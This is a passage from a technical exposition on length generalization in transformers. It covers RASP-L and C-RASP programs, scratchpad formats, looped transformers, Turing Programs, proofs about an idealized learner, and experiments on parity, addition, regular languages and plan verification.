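The digits in columns a to d add up to 0, 9, 9 and 10. In reversed order, the program works out each carry from the column it has just finished:

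```
carry = (last_sum > 9) or (last_sum == 9 and last_digit == 0)
```

A column whose digits add up to more than 9 always passes on a carry. A column whose digits add up to exactly 9 passes one on only if it received one, and its answer digit shows whether it did, because that digit is 0 with an incoming carry and 9 without one.

| Column | Sum of its digits | Last sum, last answer digit | Carry | Answer digit |
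|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 10 | – | 0 | 0 |
| c | 9 | 10, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 9 | 9, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 9, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The answer so far works as a built-in scratchpad, so the program never has to look beyond the neighbouring column.

In forward order, the network must write the digit for column a first, and that digit depends on column d. A RASP-L program can't step through the columns one by one, so it keeps a running count, from left to right, of the columns whose sums are not 9. Here the counts are 1, 1, 1 and 2. A carry travels left to the leftmost column whose count is one lower than that of the column where it started, so the carry from column d, with count 2, reaches column a. This takes ten definitions, compared with three for the reversed carry, while the rest of the program hardly changes.

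### Easy and hard carries

Zhou and colleagues trained networks on sums with index hints and tested them on 50-digit numbers. On random numbers, which they call easy carries, networks using forward and reversed digit order both generalized well. They then tested hard carries, where a carry runs through the whole number, as in 381 + 619. Most of the 20 reversed networks were perfect on these once the training numbers had more than 40 digits. The forward networks did not generalize to hard carries at all, and they also learned the training data more slowly.

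Random sums are a poor test of the forward program. Two random digits add to exactly 9 one time in ten, so a carry that reaches a run of three columns passes through all of them only one time in a thousand. A forward network that looks only a few columns ahead will therefore rarely be wrong on random sums of any length, but sums with long carries reveal the shortcut. In reversed order, sums with short carries already test the whole rule.

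The conjecture suggests fixing this by making the training data more diverse, so that the shortcut no longer fits. Zhou and colleagues picked the length of the carry chain uniformly at random, from zero up to the length of the number, and then picked a random sum with a chain of that length. With this balanced carry sampling, forward networks generalized to 50-digit numbers even on hard carries. The forward program was as long as before, so its length had not made the task unlearnable. The result supports the conjecture's diversity condition but shows how hard the conjecture is to refute, since a failure can be blamed on either the program or the data. Here, though, Zhou and colleagues tested the second explanation by changing the data.

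Earlier researchers had already found that reversed answers and position markers help, and Zhou and colleagues mainly offered an explanation. Their scratchpad experiments are a better test of whether the conjecture can predict new results.

### Good and bad scratchpads

A single pass can't go through a long string bit by bit, flipping a running answer at every 1, but it can do one flip if the network writes down the running answer each time. Zhou and colleagues put a hint before every bit and had the network write + for even and − for odd. For the string 00110, the text is:

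```
a0 b0 c1 d1 e0 > + c - d +
```

The output starts with +, since no 1s have appeared yet. After a sign, the network writes the hint of the next 1, and after a hint, it writes the opposite of the previous sign. The last sign is the answer. Some networks trained on strings of up to 30 bits were perfect on 50-bit strings. Most were perfect once the maximum training length exceeded 35 bits, and all were once it was slightly longer.

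A second scratchpad for parity, which looks simpler to a person, has the network write the last digit of the number of 1s and then whether that digit is even or odd. No run generalized significantly to 50 bits, and training was slower than with the first scratchpad, although the outputs were much shorter. RASP-L explains the poor generalization, because finding the last digit of a count means taking a remainder, which RASP-L forbids. But parity without a scratchpad requires a remainder too, so RASP-L doesn't explain why networks could fit the training data with this scratchpad but not without one.

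For mode, the natural scratchpad lists how often each symbol occurs, from least to most frequent, and then gives the answer:

```
c a b a c a > 1 b 2 c 3 a a
```

This scratchpad makes the RASP-L program harder to write, though it looks like helpful guidance. Without it, the network only has to compare counts internally. With it, the network has to sort the counts and write them as decimal numbers, and RASP-L programs can't turn a count into an ordinary number. Networks with this scratchpad learned much more slowly and did worse on longer strings, even when Zhou and colleagues scored only the final answer. A scratchpad that listed the symbols in order of appearance, which needs no sorting, also did worse than no scratchpad. A failure to stop at the right point is an unlikely explanation, because each string contained only five different symbols and so the scratchpad hardly grew with the input.

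### Shorter program or better training signal?

A scratchpad also changes the training signal. In plain parity, a network that ignores even one random bit can do no better than guess, so a partly correct method provides little signal to learn from. With the sign-and-hint scratchpad, the network can improve on one kind of symbol at a time.

This could explain why plain parity is hard to learn, without reference to program length. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* gives a similar account of another task, deciding whether two points are connected in a graph made of either one cycle or two. No simple statistic of the input helps predict the answer, and the difficulty of learning grows roughly exponentially with the size of the graph. A network with 10 million parameters could not learn the task at size 7 or above within 100,000 training steps.

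On the mode task, the scratchpad supplied extra intermediate steps and performance fell, so more guidance doesn't always help. Reversing addition changes only the order of the symbols the network trains on, but each symbol then depends on fewer others, which both shortens the program and makes the symbol easier to learn. These two effects will often occur together, so changing the format can't fully separate them as explanations.

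### A loop inside the network

A scratchpad turns one long computation into many short passes, with the text as memory. Another option is to repeat the same layers inside the network, so that no intermediate steps have to be written out. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* uses this design and defines a matching language, n-RASP-L. A program in it repeats a legal RASP-L program a number of times that depends on the input length n, with optional steps before and after. For parity, the repeated part has two lines:

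```
bits   = shift_right(bits, 1)
answer = answer XOR bits
```

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each repetition moves the bits one place to the right, so they pass the answer position one after another. On 1101, the last bit arrives first:

| Repetition | Bit at the answer position | Running answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The final 1 means that the number of 1s is odd. Copying only repeats the shift, which works even if a symbol appears more than once. For binary addition, each repetition adds the two numbers without carrying and keeps the carries as a separate number, which the next repetition adds to the sum. This takes n + 1 repetitions and needs neither index hints nor a reversed answer.

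The looped networks were trained on inputs of up to about 20 symbols. On parity, they stayed nearly perfect on inputs longer than 40 bits. On addition and copying, they were almost perfect on inputs 10 symbols longer than in training, while ordinary networks failed on them. The ordinary networks were 20 times as deep as the repeated block, so they did not fail for lack of layers. A network that always repeated its block 20 times also did worse, which suggests that the number of repetitions has to match the input.

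Training used only the final answers and the number of repetitions. This is evidence that a network can learn the steps of a short looped program without seeing them written out. The training inputs still helped it learn them, because one-bit strings trained a single repetition, two-bit strings trained two, and training started with the shortest inputs. The main results also rely on the researchers supplying the right number of repetitions at test time. Stopping where the network was most confident worked about as well when the researchers averaged confidence over a whole test set, but less well for individual parity strings.

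Parity has no known RASP-L program, but its program is very short if loops are allowed. Which tasks count as simple therefore depends on the architecture, as one would expect if the description language has to match it.

### Turing Programs

Both methods so far need a separate design for each task. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, looked for a scratchpad format that would suit any algorithm. They based it on the Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and changes one cell of a tape at a time. Because each step changes so little, the scratchpad can consist of copies of the tape with small edits. For 4324 + 139, it runs as follows, with the letters a to j standing for the digits 0 to 9 at the place where the machine is working:

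| Tape | Carry, answer so far | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 432e + 13j | 1, 3 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| 43c + 1d | 0, 63 | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| 4d + b | 0, 463 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e + ^ | 0, 4463 | 4 + nothing = 4 |

However, copying a tape with repeated symbols is itself a task on which transformers tend to fail. Hou and colleagues used a position encoding called Hard-ALiBi, in which some attention heads attend only to the few nearest tokens and others attend to the whole context. This suits a copying method that finds an earlier occurrence of the last n symbols and copies what followed it. The method works as long as no run of n symbols occurs twice in the string.

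Hou and colleagues prove that a RASP program whose length grows at most in proportion to n can simulate a Turing machine in this way for a number of steps exponential in n. The input must not repeat any run of n symbols, and the machine must never produce such a repeat or leave the cells of the input. The first condition is harder to meet for longer inputs. For example, there are only 1,024 different runs of ten bits, so every string of more than 1,033 bits repeats one. Longer inputs therefore need a larger n and a longer program, although n has to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length if the symbols are random. This means the theorem doesn't provide the single program for all lengths that the conjecture requires. The program avoids index arithmetic but isn't full RASP-L, because its tokens can take more values than an 8-bit integer can.

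In practice the format worked well up to about twice the training length:

| Task | Longest in training | Test length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplication by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Fitting a line by gradient descent | 50 data points | 80 data points | 95% |

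Results for adding longer numbers varied considerably between random starting weights. Hard-ALiBi did much better than the other position encodings with the same scratchpad, so the scratchpad format alone was not enough.

To test more general algorithms, Hou and colleagues trained networks on ten random Turing machines. The networks predicted the next step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. But the test covered only single steps, and even rare errors add up over a long computation. If errors are independent, a network that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time.

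### Which step-by-step traces extend to longer inputs?

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on the algorithms that transformers with a scratchpad can be guaranteed to extend to longer inputs. If a C-RASP program can compute each next symbol of the written trace, and the trace uses a fixed, finite set of symbols, then the task it solves must lie in TC⁰, the class of problems that counting circuits of fixed depth can decide. This holds however long the trace is. Transformers without a scratchpad are already limited to TC⁰. Earlier work showed that a scratchpad lets transformers simulate any Turing machine, but that result only concerns what they can represent.

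In the proof, Alice holds the input and Bob writes the trace. A C-RASP program uses the input almost entirely through counts, so Alice only has to send Bob a fixed number of them. Suppose she sends three counts about an input of 1,000 bits. Each lies between 0 and 1,000, so there are about a billion possible messages, compared with 2^1000 possible inputs. In general, the number of messages grows only as a power of the input length. A counting circuit of moderate size can therefore compute Alice's message and look up Bob's final answer in a table, without computing the trace.

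For tasks outside TC⁰, length generalization will therefore keep failing at some longer test lengths, however long the training inputs become. The argument assumes idealized training, so it doesn't rule out a real network generalizing from 30 symbols to 60 on such a task.

Parity lies within TC⁰, so the theorem allows a finite-alphabet trace for it, but the format still matters. Kraus and colleagues compared two formats. For the string 0010100, the first gives the running parity after every bit, E E O O E E E, with E for even and O for odd. To write the fifth symbol, the network has to find the fifth bit, which is the same kind of lookup that makes copying repeated bits hard. The second format records only the changes, E O E. The network can write this trace by counting, because the trace has one more symbol than the input has 1s. Networks trained on up to 30 bits generalized to 60 bits with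 the second format but not with the first. The second format does not use the index hints that Zhou and colleagues used.

To get beyond TC⁰, Kraus and colleagues let the set of symbols grow with the input. Each cell of the tape gets a marker of its own, called a signpost, which generalizes index hints. Signposts identify the cell but not its current value, because a machine may rewrite the same cell many times and finding the latest entry is another lookup that doesn't extend well. The trace therefore records each change together with the old value. The program can then calculate a balance for every symbol s:

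balance(s) = initial(s) + changes to s − changes from s,

where initial(s) is 1 if the cell started with s and 0 otherwise. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the trace records 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. The balance of 1 is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, and the balance of 0 is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the cell now holds 1. The current value always has a balance of 1 and every other symbol has 0, so the program never has to find the latest change.

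With these two devices, Kraus and colleagues prove that a program in an extension of C-RASP can simulate any Turing machine, and that idealized training would extend it to longer inputs. For a machine with one tape, each step uses four symbols. A thousand steps on a 100-cell tape therefore use 4,000 symbols, whereas a Turing Program that copied the tape at every step would need at least 100,000. The simulation also handles repeated runs of symbols, which Hou and colleagues forbid. Kraus and colleagues argue that forbidding such runs means some Turing machines can't be simulated.

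A real model has a fixed vocabulary, but its context is also limited, so half as many signposts as the context has positions would be enough. The model still has to learn all of them from short inputs, so Kraus and colleagues started the signposts at a random number in each training example. This way, even short examples covered the later signposts.

The method was tested on evaluating logical formulas and on tracking five objects through a series of swaps, two tasks that complexity theorists believe lie outside TC⁰. The models were trained on inputs of up to 30 steps or symbols. Signposts clearly improved performance on longer formulas. On swaps, models trained with signposts alone generalized to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved the results further. These results come from the best three runs for each format, chosen on validation data that included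 longer inputs, so they show what training can achieve rather than what it usually achieves. The swap experiments also changed more than the length of the program. The training objective gave signposts seven times the normal weight, and the trace that recorded changes ended by comparing how often each object had entered and left each place.

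## Can the conjecture be stated precisely and proved?

Zhou and colleagues never fully specified RASP-L's rules on indices and counts, so nobody can prove that a task has no RASP-L program. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by building on Yang and Chiang's 2024 language C-RASP, which defines every operation exactly. They proved that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program.

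### Counting and comparing

A C-RASP program is a list of definitions. Each one gives every position i either a truth value or a whole number, using only the input and earlier definitions.

| Operation | Result at position i |
|---|---|
| Symbol test | True if position i holds a given symbol |
| `not`, `and` | Combinations of earlier truth values |
| `C1 ≤ C2` | True if the first count is at most the second |
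| `#[j ≤ i] P(j)` | The number of positions up to i where P is true |
| `C1 + C2`, `C1 − C2`, `1` | Arithmetic on counts |
| `P ? C1 : C2` | C1 if P is true, otherwise C2 |

The program accepts a string if the last truth value it computes is true at the string's last position. A program can compare any two counts, which RASP-L does not allow, but it can't take a remainder or fetch the symbol at a chosen earlier position. These limits suit transformers, which can store counts as proportions and compare them. Yang and colleagues note in their algebraic study that one idealized type of transformer with fixed-precision numbers recognizes exactly the languages that have C-RASP programs.

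Huang and colleagues added two kinds of position information to the original language, position-free C-RASP, to make positional C-RASP. A periodic function depends only on the remainder when i is divided by a fixed number, so it can distinguish even positions from odd ones. A local function restricts a count to positions at certain fixed distances from i, such as the position just before it.

A position-free program can check whether brackets of one type balance:

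```
opens      = #[j ≤ i] (symbol j is an opening bracket)
closes     = #[j ≤ i] (symbol j is a closing bracket)
violation  = opens < closes
violations = #[j ≤ i] violation(j)
balanced   = (violations = 0) and (opens = closes)
```

On the string "())(", the totals match but the order is wrong:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| `opens` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
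| `closes` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `violation` | F | F | T | F |
| `violations` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `balanced` | F | T | F | F |

The program rejects the string because the third bracket has no matching opening bracket, and the count of violations never returns to 0. Column 2 is true because the first two symbols balance on their own. The same five lines work for strings of any length and any depth of nesting.

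### Tasks with no program

The proof that parity has no C-RASP program starts with position-free programs and strings that contain only the letter a. At position i of such a string, a count of symbols is either i or 0. Comparing sums of these counts means comparing two straight lines, which cross at most once. For example, 2i ≤ i + 10 is true up to position 10 and false afterward. Past some point, every such comparison keeps the same truth value. A count of the positions where a comparison is true then either stops growing or grows by 1 at each step, so it is also a straight line from there on, and the same argument applies to the next level of nesting. Since a program has finitely many levels, its answer eventually stops changing as the string grows, so it can't tell an even number of a's from an odd number in long strings.

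A periodic function makes this task easy, because the program only has to check whether the last position is even. Parity remains impossible because b's can stand between the a's. Suppose a positional program for parity used periods of 2 and 3 and looked back at most 4 positions. Huang and colleagues would put 6 b's before every a and 5 after it. Every a then falls at the same point in both periods, and no local function can link one a to another. The position functions no longer help, so the program could be rewritten as a position-free one that tells whether a string of a's has even length, which is impossible. Suitable padding exists for any periods and distances. A program can handle parity up to a fixed length by listing the even counts, but the list has to grow with that length.

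The flip-flop task, which also has no C-RASP program, looks even simpler. Given a string of a's, b's and e's, the task is to decide whether the last letter other than e is a b. An automaton needs only two states to do this. C-RASP can count the a's and b's, but it has no operation that finds the most recent one. Huang and colleagues show that a C-RASP program for flip-flop could be extended to detect two b's with only e's between them. They then build on a 2008 theorem by Krebs to prove that no C-RASP program can detect this pattern.

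RASP-L and C-RASP lead to different predictions about whether transformers can generalize to longer inputs on the flip-flop task. The lookup that finds the latest start marker in Zhou and colleagues' counting program would also find the latest a or b, so the task seems to have a short RASP-L program. But transformers fail to generalize to longer inputs on this task, as expected from C-RASP.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no positional C-RASP program can copy strings with repeated symbols, although RASP-L's written rules seem to allow a four-line program for this task. They use the same kind of Alice-and-Bob argument as Kraus and colleagues. If Alice holds the first half of an input and Bob the second, Alice can tell Bob everything that a program computes in his half by sending a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. To copy a random string of 1,000 bits,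 Bob would need all 1,000. Addition has no program either, because adding zero to a number amounts to copying it.

### The idealized learner

Huang and colleagues' theorem concerns a learner that nobody could run. For each context length n, it considers the transformers that accept inputs of up to n symbols and keeps those that match the task on every input of length n/2 or less. Among these, it picks one whose complexity penalty is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The theorem is about whether this transformer is also correct on inputs between n/2 and n. The penalty adds up:

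- the number of layers and heads;
- the number of bits of precision in the weights and the attention scores;
- the rank of the matrices that carry values between positions, which limits how many independent quantities a head can move;
- the size of the weights and vectors;
- the squares of the attention scores that come from positions alone, summed over all distances.

The last term discourages attention between distant positions that never occur together in the training inputs. Without it, a network could fit every short input and still have arbitrary attention scores at larger distances.

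The learner roughly follows the minimum description length principle, since it selects the simplest hypothesis that fits the data without errors. But its penalty measures simplicity by layers, heads, bits and weights, not by the length of a C-RASP program.

Width doesn't appear either, because at fixed precision a network of fixed width can distinguish only a limited number of position vectors, so the networks have to get wider as n grows. No single ordinary transformer of this kind covers every length, and the learner produces an infinite series of different networks. To define when two of them run the same algorithm, Huang and colleagues introduce a Limit Transformer, which is used only in the proof and never trained. It has a fixed width and precision, accepts inputs of any length, and adds an extra term φ(j, i) to the score between positions j and i. This term stores the part of the score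 that comes from positions alone, which takes extra width in an ordinary network. Networks of different widths can therefore correspond to the same Limit Transformer.

The theorem covers Limit Transformers that satisfy two restrictions. Their position vectors must be periodic, which means that they repeat after a fixed number of positions. The term φ must be local, which means that it depends only on the distance between the positions and is zero beyond some fixed distance. For any task, the theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

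1. A periodic and local Limit Transformer computes the task at every length.
2. The learner's penalties stay below a fixed bound, and there is a threshold N₀ such that, for every n above N₀, its network is correct on all inputs up to length n.

A second theorem converts any positional C-RASP program into a Limit Transformer of this kind. Together, the two theorems give a result that Huang, Yang and colleagues state informally in the talk *A Formal Framework For Length Generalization in Transformers*: if a task has a C-RASP program, idealized training generalizes from length N to 2N when N is large. If the program is position-free, the result holds even for transformers without position vectors.

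### How the proof works

The argument from a C-RASP program to the guarantee has four main steps.

1. **From program to Limit Transformer.** Each count becomes a head that attends equally to all earlier positions, and each comparison becomes a feed-forward step. For a local function, φ directs attention to the right distance.
2. **A ceiling on the penalty.** For every n, the Limit Transformer can be turned back into an ordinary transformer with context length n. Its width grows with n, but its penalty stays below a fixed ceiling. The learner looks for the lowest penalty, so its own choices stay below a ceiling too.
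3. **Finitely many algorithms.** A ceiling on layers, weights and precision leaves only finitely many settings of the ordinary parameters. The position scores need more work, because a network could place a nonzero score at an ever greater distance as n grows. Each nonzero score adds at least a fixed amount to the penalty. If the learner kept paying for distant scores, cutting its larger networks down to shorter contexts would give networks that still fit the training inputs and cost less. This contradicts the learner's choice of a nearly minimal penalty, so one fixed distance limit holds for all large n.
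4. **Elimination.** Every wrong algorithm on the finite list makes a mistake on some particular input. Once the training inputs are long enough to include it, the learner can no longer choose that algorithm.

For example, suppose the list contains two wrong algorithms whose first mistakes occur at lengths 12 and 40. Training on all inputs up to length 40, which corresponds to n = 80, rules out both. From then on, the learner can choose only correct algorithms.

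The proof does not establish how long the list is or when the last mistake appears, so it gives no value for N₀. Later work addresses how long the training inputs must be.

### What the theorem says about training

The theorem's architecture resembles a real transformer much more than its learner resembles real training:

| | In the theorem | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every input up to half the context length | A sample of inputs |
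| Choice of network | Nearly the lowest penalty among all networks that fit | Whatever gradient descent reaches |
| Penalty | Stated explicitly | No such term, though random starting weights tend to keep position scores small |
| Use of positions | Only distances may affect the computation | Random offsets during training encourage this |
| Attention scores | Multiplied by the logarithm of the input length | Usually no such factor |
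| Feed-forward step | May jump abruptly from 0 to 1 | Can approximate a jump |

The proof does not analyze gradient descent. Huang and colleagues defend this idealization by pointing out that guarantees for realistic training of deep networks are hard to obtain even when the test inputs resemble the training inputs. The proof also covers only transformers with learned absolute position vectors or no position encoding, so it does not apply to the many current models that use rotary encodings.

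The theorem also differs from Zhou and colleagues' conjecture. It assumes training on every input up to a given length instead of their diversity condition. More importantly, it requires only that some program exist, not that the program be short. A C-RASP program of ten million lines gives the same guarantee as one of three lines, although the threshold N₀ may differ.

Copying without repeated symbols shows how much this matters. RASP-L does it in one line, with a lookup. The C-RASP program in Huang and colleagues' talk has to count, for each pair of symbols, how often the second directly followed the first. With the 100 symbols that Zhou and colleagues used, this means 10,000 counts. The theorem covers the task despite the length of this program. The proof therefore supports the idea that a restricted language can separate tasks that extend to longer inputs from those that don't, but not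 the stronger principle that transformers learn the shortest program that fits their data.

The theorem is also weaker in predicting failure. A learner might still generalize from length n/2 to n on a task that no periodic and local Limit Transformer can compute. Huang and colleagues prove failure on such a task only for the case where test lengths may outgrow training lengths as fast as necessary. They also leave open whether some tasks have a suitable Limit Transformer but no C-RASP program. If a task has no C-RASP program, failure is therefore a prediction that experiments have to check.

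### Experiments with lengths up to 150

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths of 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. An answer counted only if every output symbol was correct. For each task, they generally averaged five runs that had reached 100 per cent accuracy at the training lengths. On eight algorithmic tasks, the results matched the programs:

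| Task | Position-free program | Positional program | Success at 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, two symbols | Yes | Yes | With or without position vectors |
| Most frequent of 26 letters | Yes | Yes | With or without position vectors |
| Sorting | Yes | Yes | With or without position vectors |
| Three interleaved majorities | None found | Yes | With position vectors |
| Copying, no repeats | Provably none | Yes | With position vectors |
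| Copying, repeats | Provably none | Provably none | No |
| Parity | Provably none | Provably none | No |
| Addition | Provably none | Provably none | No |

Huang and colleagues' parity result is more informative than Zhou and colleagues', because this time the networks learned the training data. Huang and colleagues varied the number of 1s evenly. Their networks with position vectors fit strings of up to 50 bits perfectly but failed on longer ones. The addition result is harder to interpret, since even networks with 12 layers often levelled off at around 99 per cent accuracy on the training lengths.

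Huang and colleagues also tested 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize. Bhattamishra and colleagues assembled the collection in 2020 and found that recurrent networks did well on all of it, while transformers did not. Huang and colleagues found positional programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers generalized to longer strings on the 13 and failed on the other four. Nine of the 13 also have position-free programs, and transformers without position vectors succeeded on those nine too.

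The four failures were flip-flop and three languages that involve divisibility. One of these requires both an even length and an even number of 1s. Another requires the number of 0s minus the number of 1s to be a multiple of 3. The third forbids an odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s.

Older measures of complexity were much worse predictors. Dot-depth, a standard measure of how complicated a regular language is, equals 2 for flip-flop and 12 for bracket strings nested up to 12 deep, yet transformers failed on flip-flop and succeeded on the bracket strings. The circuit class AC⁰, which researchers have sometimes compared with transformers, contains copying and addition but not majority, even though majority is easy for transformers and the other two are hard. The recurrent networks' success also suggests that C-RASP captures something specific to transformers rather than the tasks'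 general difficulty.

Huang and colleagues chose the network size for each task by accuracy on lengths 51 to 100, so the successes show what a well-chosen transformer can do. The failures are more convincing because they occurred even with sizes chosen to favor success.

### Which regular languages have a program?

Huang and colleagues needed a separate program or proof for each language. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues published an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a position-free C-RASP program. It works on the set of effects that strings can have on the state of the language's automaton, and runs in time polynomial in the size of this set. The algorithm repeatedly tries to account for part of the automaton's behaviour with a bounded counter. A program exists if and only if counters can account for all of the behaviour.

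The leading example is a pair of languages that look almost the same. The language `(ab + bbaa)*` contains the strings made from the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and `(ab + aabb)*` uses ab and aabb. Only the first has a C-RASP program, and transformers generalized to longer strings only on that language.

The running balance of a's minus b's helps to explain the difference. In the first language, the block ab takes the balance up to 1 and back, while bbaa takes it down through −1, −2 and −1. Every completed bbaa visits −1 twice and −2 once. A program can check this ratio at every step, however many ab blocks the string contains. In the second language, both blocks pass through 1, so extra ab blocks can hide a mistake:

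| String | In the language? | Balance after each letter |
|---|---|---|
| aabbaabb | Yes | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 |
| abaababb | No | 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 |

Both strings reach 0 twice, 1 four times and 2 twice, so counting these visits can't tell them apart. A more elaborate program could, but the algorithm shows that no single program works for all strings of this language.

Yang and colleagues sorted 125 regular languages into four groups:

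| Group | Example | Position-free program |
|---|---|---|
| The automaton never returns to a state it has left | The string starts with b | Yes |
| Other languages with a program | ab repeated any number of times | Yes |
| No program, but a one-way automaton helped by a reversible one is enough | The number of b's is even | No |
| All other regular languages | The last letter is b | No |

The last example may seem surprising, because a transformer can read the current letter directly. Yang and colleagues removed this shortcut by placing a separator after every letter and asking for the automaton's state only at the separators. They argue that inserting symbols that don't change the state shouldn't prevent a model from tracking it. With these symbols added, the task becomes flip-flop.

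Yang and colleagues trained transformers without position vectors on strings of up to 50 letters and published accuracy curves up to length 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths in the two groups with programs. In the other two, it fell rapidly, usually soon after length 50. The same division appeared when they averaged five successful runs per language instead of reporting the best one, and when they used ten times as much data. It also appeared on 50 more complicated languages, with training on lengths up to 200.

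Li and Cotterell suggested in 2025 that transformers consistently fail outside the first group. Yang and colleagues reply that Li and Cotterell tested only three languages from the second group, and that they used a single yes-or-no answer for each string, whereas the C-RASP studies used an output at every step. The step-by-step format gives the transformer much more information about the state it should track, so its success on the second group may depend partly on that format.

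In both studies, transformers failed to generalize on every tested regular language that has no program in the version of C-RASP matching the network. For instance, the language of even-length strings of a's has a positional program but no position-free one, and transformers succeed on it only with position vectors. Yang and colleagues tried up to 1,000 random starting points per language to find five runs that fit the training lengths, and they chose network sizes by accuracy on the longest test strings. Both choices favour success, so the lack of exceptions is more convincing.

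At least one task outside these collections is an exception. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, small transformers generalized to longer inputs on the k-hop induction task, contrary to C-RASP's prediction. The theorem permits this, so the lack of a C-RASP program is a strong empirical warning that transformers will fail on longer inputs, but it doesn't guarantee failure for every moderate increase in length.

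### Growing vocabularies and plan verification

C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet, but longer inputs often contain new symbols. For example, a plan for moving 50 balls needs names for balls that never appear in a plan for moving 10. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces C*-RASP, an extension of the language that handles such inputs.

C*-RASP divides the symbols into a fixed set, such as the names of actions, and a growing set of numbered objects. A program can test for a particular action, but it can only compare objects with each other, checking whether an object near one position equals an object near another or differs from it by a fixed number. To check the action "pick up ball 7 in room 2", for example, it can count the earlier statements that place the same ball in the same room, so it needs no rule about ball 7. Sarrof and colleagues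 prove a version of Huang and colleagues' theorem in which the idealized learner sees only short inputs and a limited range of object numbers. When they train real networks, they shift the object numbers at random so that the network also learns vectors for the higher ones.

They apply the theory to plan verification, where the input gives a starting state, a list of actions and a goal. The transformer has to decide whether every action is possible when its turn comes and whether the plan reaches the goal. This depends on knowing which facts are true at each step, and the difficulty depends on how actions change facts:

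| Kind of planning problem | How to tell whether a fact is true | C*-RASP program |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only make facts true | It was true at the start, or some action has made it true | Always exists |
| Every listed effect really changes something | Starting value + times made true − times made false | Always exists |
| Actions may repeat an effect that already holds | Find the last action that affected it | None for some problems |
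| Effects depend on the current state | May require parity | None for some problems |

The second row works because a fact must alternate between true and false, so the sum is always 0 or 1. Kraus and colleagues' signpost method uses the same kind of balance. If actions may repeat an effect, the sum can be wrong. Suppose a bag starts without red balls, and the plan adds red twice and then removes all red balls. The sum is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, but the bag contains no red. The transformer must instead determine which action came last, which is the flip-flop task again.

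Sarrof and colleagues trained transformers on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. The three settings were a robot that carries balls between rooms, coloured balls in bags, and the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on a grid of 25. Accuracy remained high on the versions that have programs, but fell as plans grew longer on the bag task with repeated effects. When they varied plan length and the number of objects separately, accuracy on this bag task fell as either increased, while it remained high in both tests on the versions in which every effect changes something.

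Lights Out gave the sharpest contrast. In the usual formulation, each light has one press action, whose result depends on which lights are on. Transformers did no better than chance on this version. Sarrof and colleagues then gave each press a different name for every combination of the lights it affects, so pressing a corner light became eight actions. Transformers generalized perfectly to longer plans in this version, even though it has far more actions. The new names record the state of the lights in the plan, much as a scratchpad would, so the transformer only has to check that they are consistent.

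Many standard planning problems belong to the easy class. Sarrof and colleagues report that for 70 per cent of the domains in the learning track of a 2023 planning competition, the problem generators produce only problems in which every effect changes something. Their results cover checking a plan in a single pass, without a scratchpad. They leave open the harder problem of finding a plan.

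## How long must the training examples be?

Huang and colleagues proved that a threshold N₀ exists for every task with a C-RASP program, but their proof doesn't give its value. Knowing only that a threshold exists is of little use. In 1967, Gold described a learner that goes through a list of all the functions in a class and returns the first one that fits the examples. It eventually settles on the right function in any class that an algorithm can list, and such classes include many tasks that transformers fail to extend to longer inputs. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) point out that the required length might be finite but impractically large, so experiments would show only failure. They ask how this length depends on the complexity of the task's program.

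Their learner, the minimum-complexity interpolator, receives the correct answer for every input of up to N symbols and returns the simplest program that gets them all right. If "simplest" means shortest, this is what Zhou and colleagues claim transformers tend to do (their MDL principle), except that the programs here can be in any language. This search is far too slow for practical use, but it separates the effect of input length from the difficulties of gradient descent.

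The length complexity of a task is the smallest N for which training on examples up to length N gives the learner a program that is correct on inputs of every length. For a class of programs, Chen and colleagues define N(c) as the largest length complexity of any task that has a program of complexity at most c.

### The shortest disagreement

Chen and colleagues prove that N(c) depends only on how long two different functions can go on agreeing:

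N(c) = max over f ≠ g of min { |x| : f(x) ≠ g(x) },

where f and g range over the functions with programs of complexity at most c. For each pair, we find the shortest input on which the two functions disagree. N(c) is the length of this input for the pair that takes longest to separate.

Suppose two different functions f and g agree on every input of up to N symbols. Their training sets are then identical, so any learner gives the same answer for both and is wrong about at least one. No learner can therefore succeed with inputs shorter than N(c). If the training inputs are as long as N(c), the true program fits them, so the interpolator returns a program that is no more complex than the true one. The two programs must compute the same function, because otherwise they would disagree on some training input, and both fit the data.

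Finite automata give a small example, which Yang and colleagues use in the slides for their talk *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*. An unknown automaton with two states gives these answers:

| String | (empty) | a | b | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

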